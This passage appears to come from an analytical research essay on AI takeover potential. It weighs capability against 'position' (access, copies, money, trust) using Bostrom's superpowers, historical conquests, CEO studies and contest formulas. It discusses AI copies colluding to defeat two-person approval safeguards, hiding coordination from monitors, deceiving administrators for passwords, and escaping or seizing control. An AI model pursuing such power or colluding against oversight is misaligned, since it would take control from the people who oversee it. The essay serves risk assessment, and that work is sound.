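The other method starts from the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

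The estimate applies only to tasks the models could already do, and it measures output rather than the number of separate instances. It is also more than a year old, and OpenAI's computing power has grown a great deal since it was made.

To track stored copies of a model, a developer can list the places where it keeps the weights and the people and systems that can read them. Once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can make a complete list.

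### Who holds the position?

"The system" could mean one running instance, all the copies of a model, a product line or the company behind it, and their positions are very different. A single instance may have one customer's password for a few minutes. The model has millions of such instances, users trust the product, and the company has the bank account and the contracts for computing power.

Sharkey and colleagues' broad definition of an AI system, which Stix and colleagues adopt, works well for capability but less well for position, because much of a system's position belongs to the product rather than the model. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, the new model gets more than a billion weekly users on its first day, before it has earned anyone's trust. A safety assessment of a new model should therefore include the position it will inherit.

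Responsibility for an agent can also be divided among parties who each see only part of what it could do. HubSpot, a business software company, offers agents that run on OpenAI's models and that its customers configure themselves. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform can't anticipate every way its customers will use the agents, while the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

For a deliberate takeover, the position that matters is the one held by whatever group would act together towards the same end. Many copies of a model may share a flaw without forming such a group, and the resulting failures could be disastrous without being an attempt to take over. If a thousand copies misread the same date format and pay every invoice twice, the losses could be large, but none of the copies gains any control over what the others have. Stein warns about correlated failures of this kind,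 in which one bad update affects every agent built on a model.

If the copies do act together, their combined position can be greater than the sum of their individual positions. Banks often require one employee to request a large payment and another to approve it. If a bank gives these jobs to two copies of the same model, neither copy can move the money alone, but they can do it together. The safeguard then works only if the copies wouldn't collude.

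Copies of an AI system might cooperate because they share the same weights. If training has given one copy a bad goal, the others may well have it too, and each can probably predict what the others will do. But copies also have different instructions and information. If one is negotiating for a buyer and another for the seller, and each cares mainly about its own task, they are opponents. Copies that wanted to cooperate would still need a way to coordinate without alerting the people watching them, or another copy that might report them.

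A person could also make the copies act together. Anyone who can change the instructions for every copy of a model can direct them all, even if the copies have not agreed to coordinate. In that case, much of the position effectively belongs to that person.

An auditor who doesn't know whether a system's copies would cooperate can still estimate a range for its position. The minimum is what a single instance holds. A cautious upper estimate is everything the copies could do together, though even this could be too low if different models colluded. Experiments could narrow the range by giving copies a chance to collude in a realistic simulation of their jobs. Even without a single holder, people could gradually lose control by coming to depend on thousands of unconnected systems, each too useful to switch off.

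## Whether superior intelligence alone produces power

Some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent AI system could gain power even if it started with no money, no access and nobody's trust, because it could use its intelligence to acquire everything else it needed. Others think power comes mostly from tools, positions of authority and other people's cooperation, and that extra intelligence achieves little without them.

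Some definitions of intelligence already include power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. Whether intelligence produces power is only an interesting question if intelligence means abilities that a system would keep on a machine cut off from the outside world, such as skill at planning, science or persuasion, and excludes things like an army or a presidency.

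### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans are physically weaker than chimpanzees, but whether chimpanzees survive now depends on what humans do with the forests they live in. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter where he discusses takeover. If a small improvement in brains made that much difference, a system far more intelligent than people might have as much power over them as they have over chimpanzees.

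Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI seeking control of the world. The right-hand column below, which is not from Bostrom, shows what each superpower would need from outside the system.

| Superpower | How an AI could use it | What it would need from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | To make itself more intelligent | Computing power and a way to modify itself |
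| Strategising | To reach distant goals and overcome opposition | Information about its opponents |
| Social manipulation | To escape human control and win support | Someone to talk to |
| Hacking | To steal hardware, money and infrastructure | A connection to other computers |
| Technology research | To create weapons, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | To earn money for a takeover | Customers and a way to receive payment |

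An AI wouldn't need all six of Bostrom's superpowers at the start, because some abilities can produce others. A system that was very good at AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could outwit any single security team would not yet have the hacking superpower. Almost by definition, a system with several such powers could overcome its opponents if it had the means to use them. It is less clear whether any system could get that far ahead.

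In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a critical review of Bostrom's book, New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that power need not grow in step with intelligence. He points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth produced nothing like human dominance. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with people as people compare with mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared with a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't control them.

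Other animals give Davis some support. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that lions and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Its author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area dominates the others. Humans look like an exception. They may have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't, in which case the comparison doesn't show whether there is another threshold above humans.

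In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, replied that the gap between AI and people could be far larger than the one between elephants and mice. Its argument relies mainly on speed. Bostrom had calculated that a millionfold speedup over the human brain is physically possible, which would allow about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had dismissed speed, arguing that a slower machine can do anything a faster one can if you are willing to wait. MIRI answered that saving time is the advantage that worries Bostrom. This seems right for any contest, since an opponent may not be willing to wait. But Bostrom's calculation is not a forecast, and MIRI accepts that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it could matter more than thinking quickly, and people would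 find it easier to monitor the AI.

Culture is another explanation for human dominance. People have had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time they had no writing, cities or engines. Their power grew as each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe modern humans as "superintelligent" compared with people before technology, although the two differ little biologically. They therefore think the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

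The cultural explanation can be overstated. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one participant described the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago as closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern human with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Culture also depends on mental abilities. Researchers have variously credited the ability to use symbols, to nest one idea inside another, or to share intentions with others. A small change in intelligence may therefore have started the accumulation of knowledge, even if it took thousands of years of accumulation to make humans powerful.

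An AI system would not have to repeat those thousands of years. Developers train language models on a large part of what humanity has written, so AI systems begin with a great deal of the accumulated knowledge that may have made humans powerful. Computers also already store and transmit information much better than people do. But culture also includes things that nobody can download, such as a steelworks, which a model doesn't gain by reading every book about steelmaking.

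### Starting with almost nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, think a system could start without industry of its own. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the book's online supplement, they expect it to run on existing computers and take control of existing industrial machines. It could use those machines to build better robot factories, or use existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from people. A handful of humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that started with an industrial base would find it easier.

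The savannah comparison makes gaining power through intelligence sound simpler than it is. Early humans had an enormous amount of time, and no more advanced civilisation was trying to stop them. An AI would start from an industrial base whose owners restrict access and check orders. To use a DNA synthesis laboratory, it would first have to persuade, pay or deceive the people who run it, or break into their systems. The argument works if the AI can communicate with the outside world and is good enough at one of these methods.

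Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity would face many instances of an AI rather than a single mind. A company that has trained one capable model can run copies of it on all its computers. The two estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, though they put little weight on comparing an instance with a person. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes a similar argument about AI merely as capable as humans. It compares such AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

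This argument is a good reply to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a single confined genius, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone is enough. Copies are part of a system's position, and they need computers to run on. The 200,000 instances of GPT-5 existed because OpenAI had the chips and the customers. A superintelligence on one sealed machine could divide its time among many tasks, but it couldn't run a population of copies until it acquired more machines.

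A few small groups in history have taken over much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec Empire, with its millions of subjects, had fallen. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a huge region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and only somewhat better technology and strategy.

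Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stress how much the Spaniards owed to local allies and disease. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he took the city the next year, most of his army were local enemies of the Aztecs, especially Tlaxcalans, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders and one of their emperors. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the father of the Inca ruler Atahualpa, and Atahualpa had only just won a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived.

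Kokotajlo's argument partly withstands these objections. The Spaniards won over their allies partly through skilful diplomacy, and the Spaniards, not their allies, ended up in charge. His third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal. Disease poorly explains his success, because the peoples of the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. But Afonso captured ports, not an empire, and a kingdom was sending him ships. Other expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and similar weapons, found no allies like the Tlaxcalans, and lost all but a few of his men.

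The conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they fought, so their conquests are evidence about technology, experience and luck rather than about intelligence. They also suggest that a small force has a much better chance when the other side is already divided. Cortés found thousands of people who wanted to fight the Aztecs for their own reasons, and an AI might likewise find people who think they are using it.

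### Authority and ability

Patel thinks that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He argues that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and because it gives him a lot of authority. By contrast, Patel says, "the physicists are not running the world." AI companies mostly train their models to do specific valuable tasks, such as coding, and he doubts that this kind of skill has much to do with power. He doesn't deny that a digital mind could have a politician's talents and drives.

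An exact duplicate of the president, with the same brain and memories, would not be president. Soldiers and civil servants would keep obeying the original. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* uses the term "keyholder" power for power that depends on who someone is. One of its examples is Aragorn in *The Lord of the Rings*, who gets to rule because he is the rightful king, even though his companions are about as talented. The other kind of power depends on skill, such as that of a hacker, who can sometimes break into a system without authorized access.

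In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the remark about physicists by defining intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates "nerds from jocks". Charisma comes from the brain just as engineering skill does, so a system that surpassed human brains in every respect would have both. A reader who replied to Patel imagined an AI with a great physicist's understanding, Trump's social intuition and thousands of cooperating copies. Such a system would not have the typical physicist's weaknesses, but it would still lack a position of power, like the president's duplicate, who has the president's charisma but not the office. The duplicate could, however, run in the next election.

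Researchers can use data from Sweden to estimate how much ability helps people reach high positions. Military service was compulsory, so the armed forces tested nearly all men at about 18, before most of them had careers. The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and psychologists interviewed the men to assess qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these results with the later occupations of 1.3 million men, including 26,000 who became chief executives.

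The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability. When Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, the median rose to the top 5%. Even so, for each chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred men in management had a better combination than the median chief executive but did not run a large company during the seven years of the study.

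Their figures also show how much a very high score improved the odds. About 17% of the large-company executives came from the top 4% in cognitive ability, and the other 83% came from the remaining 96% of men. This gives:

(17 ÷ 4) ÷ (83 ÷ 96) ≈ 4.9

A man in the top group was about five times as likely as other men to run a large company, though his chances were still tiny. Patel suggests that extreme power may have even less to do with intelligence than with height. Among Swedish men, however, noncognitive ability best predicted becoming a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. Executives who had inherited a place in the family firm scored particularly low, as one would expect if family ties can secure a position.

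Politicians show a similar pattern. A Swedish study by Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) found that leadership skills and cognitive ability were both higher among elected candidates than among nominated ones. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2022) linked Finnish conscripts' test results to municipal election results from 1996 to 2017. Candidates scored higher than men in general, and winners scored higher than losers. Leadership motivation, dutifulness and striving for achievement were the strongest predictors, ahead of all three kinds of reasoning tested.

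These are correlations among men in two stable democracies, and a position such as town councillor carries far less power than control of the world. They suggest that ability helps people reach powerful positions but that other factors explain most of the outcome. They can't show what would happen outside the human range. The Swedish test sorts people into nine bands, and the top band has no upper limit, so it can't separate the very clever from the exceptional. Height might explain little about which professional basketball players succeed, because nearly all of them are tall, but a player four metres tall would have a large advantage. In the Swedish data, executives' pay and the size of their companies rose almost in a straight line with the three traits, but extending that line to a superintelligence would be guesswork.

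Patel thinks that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with how well countries do. The national comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the data are poor for many countries and wealth can raise test scores. Still, Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, which would give AI systems a great deal of power without any of them outthinking humanity. One reader replied that this should reassure nobody, because an AI that can copy itself and share memories is already a collective.

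Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop capability from turning into power, even though they accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They think researchers who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about limiting the power of capable systems, and so rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power, for example by giving each system only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

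Their confidence rests partly on a prediction that AI will be unable to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human forecasters are already close to the limit because elections involve a lot of chance. The prediction about persuasion offers less protection than it seems to, because fraudsters rarely ask people to act against what they see as their own interests. For example, an administrator might give an AI a password believing that the AI needs it to fix a fault.

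Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI isn't, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. This holds only if the people's AI works in their interest. If a security team checks a model with another copy of the same model, the second copy may share the problem it is meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the subject is power.

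### What intelligence can't hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects intelligence to achieve a great deal but not everything at once. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. More intelligence helps only until something else becomes the limit, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five such limits: the speed at which cells and machines work, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

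Amodei assumes for most of the essay that the AI is aligned and would not want to break laws or harm anyone. People's laws and habits would restrain a misaligned system much less, because they would limit it only where people could actually enforce them. The other four limits apply to any system, whatever its motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the effect of slow surroundings with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time and an AI thinks s times as fast as people, then:

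speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If thinking makes up 90% of a project and the AI thinks a thousand times as fast, the project goes about ten times as fast. Further increases in thinking speed make almost no difference, because the remaining 10% is spent waiting.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting can become the bottleneck, but they argue that better thinking also shortens the wait. An intelligent system could find the answer in old data, run many tests in parallel, or design equipment that works whichever theory is true. For example, Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested it during an eclipse. Their other main example, the Human Genome Project, is less impressive. It finished two years early on a fifteen-year schedule, a saving of about 13%, although researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with improved methods. Amodei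 agrees that intelligent systems will increasingly find ways around these limits, though never around physical laws.

Chaotic systems are a harder limit because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, starts at e and makes the forecast useless once it reaches E, the forecast lasts:

T = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

If a weather forecast's error doubles every two days and starts at a hundredth of the level that makes the forecast useless, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately extends it to about 20 days, and another tenfold improvement adds only about another week. Real weather behaves somewhat like this. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), estimated that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up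 to five days.

A long plan that depends on how particular people will react probably has a similar weakness, although no mathematical law of this kind governs politics. An agent that can watch events and adjust has much less need to predict them. A sailor who can't forecast every gust can still reach the harbour by correcting course. Limits on prediction would therefore be most serious for an isolated system that has to plan its whole escape using only what it learns from a few conversations. A system with access to cameras, email and accounts could see what went wrong and try something else.

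In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that the main obstacles are often other people. He recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm suggesting that AI would soon be able to provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Engineers already know how to build a good water system, but residents don't want higher bills, unions want to protect their members' jobs, and in many places armed gangs make money by reselling water. Fukuyama says a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have no way of overcoming them. This is too strong, since people in some poor cities have fixed their water systems by bargaining with those who stood in the way. Water reform also needs the consent of nearly everyone who could block it, whereas a system trying to seize control might need help from only a few people, who wouldn't have to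 know what they were helping with.

Despite his five limits, Amodei warned in January 2026 that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be the most serious threat to national security in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Much of the danger would come from the country's connections to the outside world, which give it a good deal of position. As Amodei described it in 2024, the country consists of millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has internet access and can order materials and give people instructions.

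### The proofs of late 2026

In 2014, Davis criticized Bostrom's example of an AI that only wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and takes over the Earth and then the galaxy to get more computing power. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Finding the proof did not require taking over the galaxy. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz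 in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A month earlier, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic had described how an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a method that overturned a basic assumption of computer science.

Mathematical proofs can be among the most impressive feats of reasoning, but proving a theorem doesn't give a model a bank account or the right to decide what Anthropic does. Claude depends on computing power that Anthropic pays for and can withdraw. A system can therefore reason at this level while other people control nearly everything it needs to act.

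An AI system's success at proving theorems is weak evidence about what it could do if it tried to gain power. Lacking a body or money is less of a handicap in mathematics than in most fields, because a proof needs no laboratory, nobody has to trust its author, and a computer can check every step. No computer can check a plan to win over a government that way, and opponents may change the problem while the plan is under way. A system that is good at proofs may therefore be less skilled at persuasion or strategy. A system that proved a theorem and gained no power might still have been able to gain some.

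The proofs also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would far outperform people, as it does at chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Research mathematics now seems to be becoming one of those tasks, though their prediction may still hold for elections and persuasion. The proofs may also change the model's position indirectly. A company that has seen Claude help solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years has more reason to give it important work, and less confidence that its own staff could spot a mistake.

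## How capability and position combine into a decisive advantage

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. The "other" advantages can include position, because a system could have money, access or allies without better technology. But the definition doesn't specify how far one kind of advantage could make up for a lack of another.

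### Decisive and major advantages

An AI could destroy most of civilisation, and itself in the process, without achieving world domination. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, by the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala, therefore adds a lower threshold called a major strategic advantage. An AI has one if its technological and other advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

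Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous on this scale without being superintelligent. It might need only a few crucial capabilities, such as hacking or social manipulation, and could be mediocre at everything else. How capable it would have to be depends on the world's defences and on what the AI already controls. A person of ordinary intelligence with the authority to launch a nuclear power's missiles could start a third world war, and so could an equally intelligent AI with the same authority. That authority would give the AI a major strategic advantage that came almost entirely from its position, but probably not a decisive one, because the war would also destroy power stations and chip factories that the AI needed.

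An AI could also have control without any formal authority. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. An auditor who checked only the AI's permissions would miss this control.

In an earlier post, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala suggested that a small edge in one crucial skill could be enough, especially if attack is easier than defence. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks that attackers generally benefit from new technology before defenders do, but that society mostly wins anyway because criminals can't do enough damage to bring it down. Schneier isn't sure this will last. Sotala adds that an AI's goals affect how capable it has to be. If it cared about the people now alive, it would have to take control without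 killing many of them, which might require more sophisticated abilities.

Stix and colleagues describe a state of vulnerability, which they compare to sitting on a powder keg. It can begin before a system has much position, because it includes access that the system could get for itself. People could create this state by giving an advanced system broad permissions in a sensitive setting, or the system could create it by getting around its restrictions.

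Stix and colleagues expect most paths from a state of vulnerability to end in loss of control eventually. Whether this is right depends on how long the state lasts and whether the yearly risk falls. If the chance of an event that triggers loss of control stays at 2% a year, the chance of at least one within 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if better safeguards halve the yearly chance every ten years, the total chance never gets much above a third. Stix and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone could rule out malfunctions in advance, but those reasons don't show that the yearly risk can't keep falling.

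### A formula for contests

Economists use contest success functions to convert each side's strength into a chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known version to study rent-seeking, in which companies or lobbyists spend money competing for favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same approach could describe wars, elections, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends Tullock's version for problems of market competition and cybersecurity investment.

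For an AI system trying to take control from people who oppose it, the formula could be:

p = Sᵐ ÷ (Sᵐ + Hᵐ), where S = c × A

Here p is the system's chance of winning, S is its strength and H is the strength of its opponents. The system's strength is its effectiveness per unit of resource, c, multiplied by the resources it holds, A. Roughly, c represents capability and A represents position. The exponent m measures how decisive a lead in strength is. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. A larger m favours the stronger side, whose chance of winning approaches 1 as m approaches infinity.

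Suppose H is 1,000 and m is 2. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented, because nobody knows how to measure any of these quantities for a real system.

| System | c | A | S = c × A | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 100 | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| Embedded | 2 | 200 | 400 | About 14% |
| Both advantages | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | Over 99% |

The isolated system, for example, has a chance of 100² ÷ (100² + 1,000²), or about 1%. Neither the isolated nor the embedded system would be likely to win, but a system with the isolated one's capability and the embedded one's resources would be almost certain to. This is the main reason to worry about giving a very capable model extensive access, even if the same access seemed safe with a weaker one. The embedded system's lead over the isolated one matters much less, because the isolated system would be ahead if it had five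 units of resources instead of one.

In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants debated an estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output ($1 billion × 10,000 = $10 trillion). Another participant objected that the team wouldn't need most of the economy, since a small part might be enough if it was the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

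Christiano thought a sudden change in which resources matter was a more realistic route. If AI research capacity went from being a small part of the economy to most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. In the formula, A would jump even though the company had acquired nothing. He thought this was fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people saw the change coming.

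### The gap between the two sides

In Tullock's formula, each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of S to H. As *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains, multiplying both sides' resources by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. If the formula is even roughly right, no fixed level of capability makes an AI's advantage decisive. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

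Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the same view of competition between countries. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he argues that the United States would not automatically dominate if it developed superintelligence a week before China, because "the gap in capabilities is what counts". If China's AI always remained nearly as good, China would be unlikely to lose its power. Similarly, people with trustworthy AI systems almost as capable as a misaligned one might be able to hold it back.

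How large a gap would be decisive depends on m. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of strength that a system would need for any chosen chance of winning:

S ÷ H = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/m)

To have a 99% chance of winning, it would have to be 99 times as strong as its opponents if m is 1, about 10 times as strong if m is 2, and 2.5 times as strong if m is 5. Sotala's suggestion that a small edge could be enough is therefore most plausible when m is high, in contests that the slightly better side nearly always wins.

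Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to get, because a weaker country that has them can still do enormous damage. Delaney notes that governments can keep their weapons' control systems off any network, and that even an attack by an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, nobody can test a first strike on the real target, and even one that destroyed 95% of 600 warheads would leave 30. An AI that depended on a few large data centres would have as much reason as a government to worry about those 30.

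Some writers also require the winner to be willing to use its advantage. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger Pimpale says an actor has a decisive advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. He discusses the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical nuclear weapons. Some of its officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union first, but President Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll. One member of the reading group doubted that the United States had the ability to win such a war, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

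Including willingness makes sense for predicting what a government will do, but latent takeover potential deliberately leaves it out.

### Quality or numbers?

Multiplying c by A means that doubling capability has the same effect as doubling resources. Other exponents give very different results. The next table keeps the same invented systems, with H at 1,000 and m at 2, but squares one component at a time.

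| System | S = c × A | S = c² × A | S = c × A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | About 1% | About 99% | About 1% |
| Embedded | About 14% | About 39% | Over 99% |
| Both advantages | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Only the ranking within each column is meaningful, because squaring a component makes the systems stronger while their opponents stay the same. The isolated system goes from far behind to far ahead when capability has the extra weight. With these numbers, it is ahead whenever the exponent on capability is more than about 1.35 times the exponent on resources. So anyone who ranks the two kinds of system assumes something about those exponents, usually without mentioning it.

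The right exponents probably differ between routes to power. Pimpale notes that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, but cyberweapons require only a computer. Capability may also deserve extra weight in hacking because a system just good enough to find a flaw in widely used software could get into every computer that runs it, while a slightly weaker system would get into none.

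The British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave the classic argument for putting the extra weight on numbers, in a 1916 book about air warfare. Suppose that two forces have n₁ and n₂ units, and that each unit destroys enemy units at a steady rate, c₁ or c₂. Each side then suffers losses in proportion to the other side's numbers:

dn₁/dt = −c₂n₂ and dn₂/dt = −c₁n₁

Lanchester counted two forces as equally strong if they lose the same proportion of their units over the same time. As Thayer Watkins shows in a short derivation, this means that c₂n₂ ÷ n₁ = c₁n₁ ÷ n₂, and therefore:

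c₁n₁² = c₂n₂²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because each extra unit adds to the force's fire and also gives the enemy another target. A side outnumbered three to one would therefore need soldiers nine times as effective to match its enemy. *Geek of the week*, an article on Lanchester in The Strategist, cites a RAND analysis of air combat in which Chinese numbers overcome an opponent's 27-to-1 advantage in quality. Under the square law, that takes √27, or about 5.2, times as many aircraft.

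Under this law, a force is also stronger when its units fight together. If 1,000 units fight 1,000 equally good ones that arrive in two groups of 500, they destroy both groups and have about 707 units left. Copies of an AI system might likewise be far more dangerous acting all at once than one after another, and defenders would do much better if they could find the copies one at a time.

But real battles don't follow the square law closely. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical battle data, none of which could establish the law. One reason is that the law assumes each unit can see its targets and switch to a new one after a kill. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) explains that when units know only the enemy's general location, strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their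 square. This brings back S = c × A. A large battle consists of many smaller fights of both kinds.

Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, examined battles of the American Civil War and found that losses depended on how many troops each side effectively engaged, so the number of units a force had mattered less than their ability to get into action. Similarly, if an AI system has a million running copies but most of them are answering questions about refunds and can't reach anything important, those copies add little to the system's strength.

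Some battle data also suggest that skill matters a great deal. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports a study by Rotte and Schmidt of what helped attackers win battles from 1600 onwards. Better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better military intelligence by 26 and better logistics by 20. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, say from 2:1 to 3:1, added only about 5 points, and better technology had no clear effect. Historians already knew who had won when they scored qualities such as leadership, which may have inflated the importance of those qualities. Even so, the results don't support a model in which only numbers count, and a very capable AI would be expected to plan and organise well.

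### Substitutes and complements

When a formula multiplies capability by resources, more of one can make up for less of the other. If the isolated system became ten times as capable, its strength would rise from 100 to 1,000, and it would have an even chance of winning without gaining any resources. In that sense the two components are substitutes, though imperfect ones, because an increase in either adds more strength when the system has more of the other.

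Other things are complements, such as left and right shoes. A hundred left shoes are no use to someone who has only one right shoe. If capability and position work like this, the scarcer component sets the limit, and the formula for strength becomes:

S = 20,000 × min(c ÷ 100, A ÷ 200)

The "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. The formula measures each component against its level in the combined system, and the 20,000 keeps that system's strength the same as before. This weakest-link formula gives the isolated, embedded and combined systems exactly the same chances as multiplication does. The two formulas give different results only when one component grows.

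| Change | Chance if S = c × A | Chance under the weakest-link formula |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated system becomes ten times as capable | 50% | About 1% |
| Embedded system gets ten times the resources | About 94% | About 14% |

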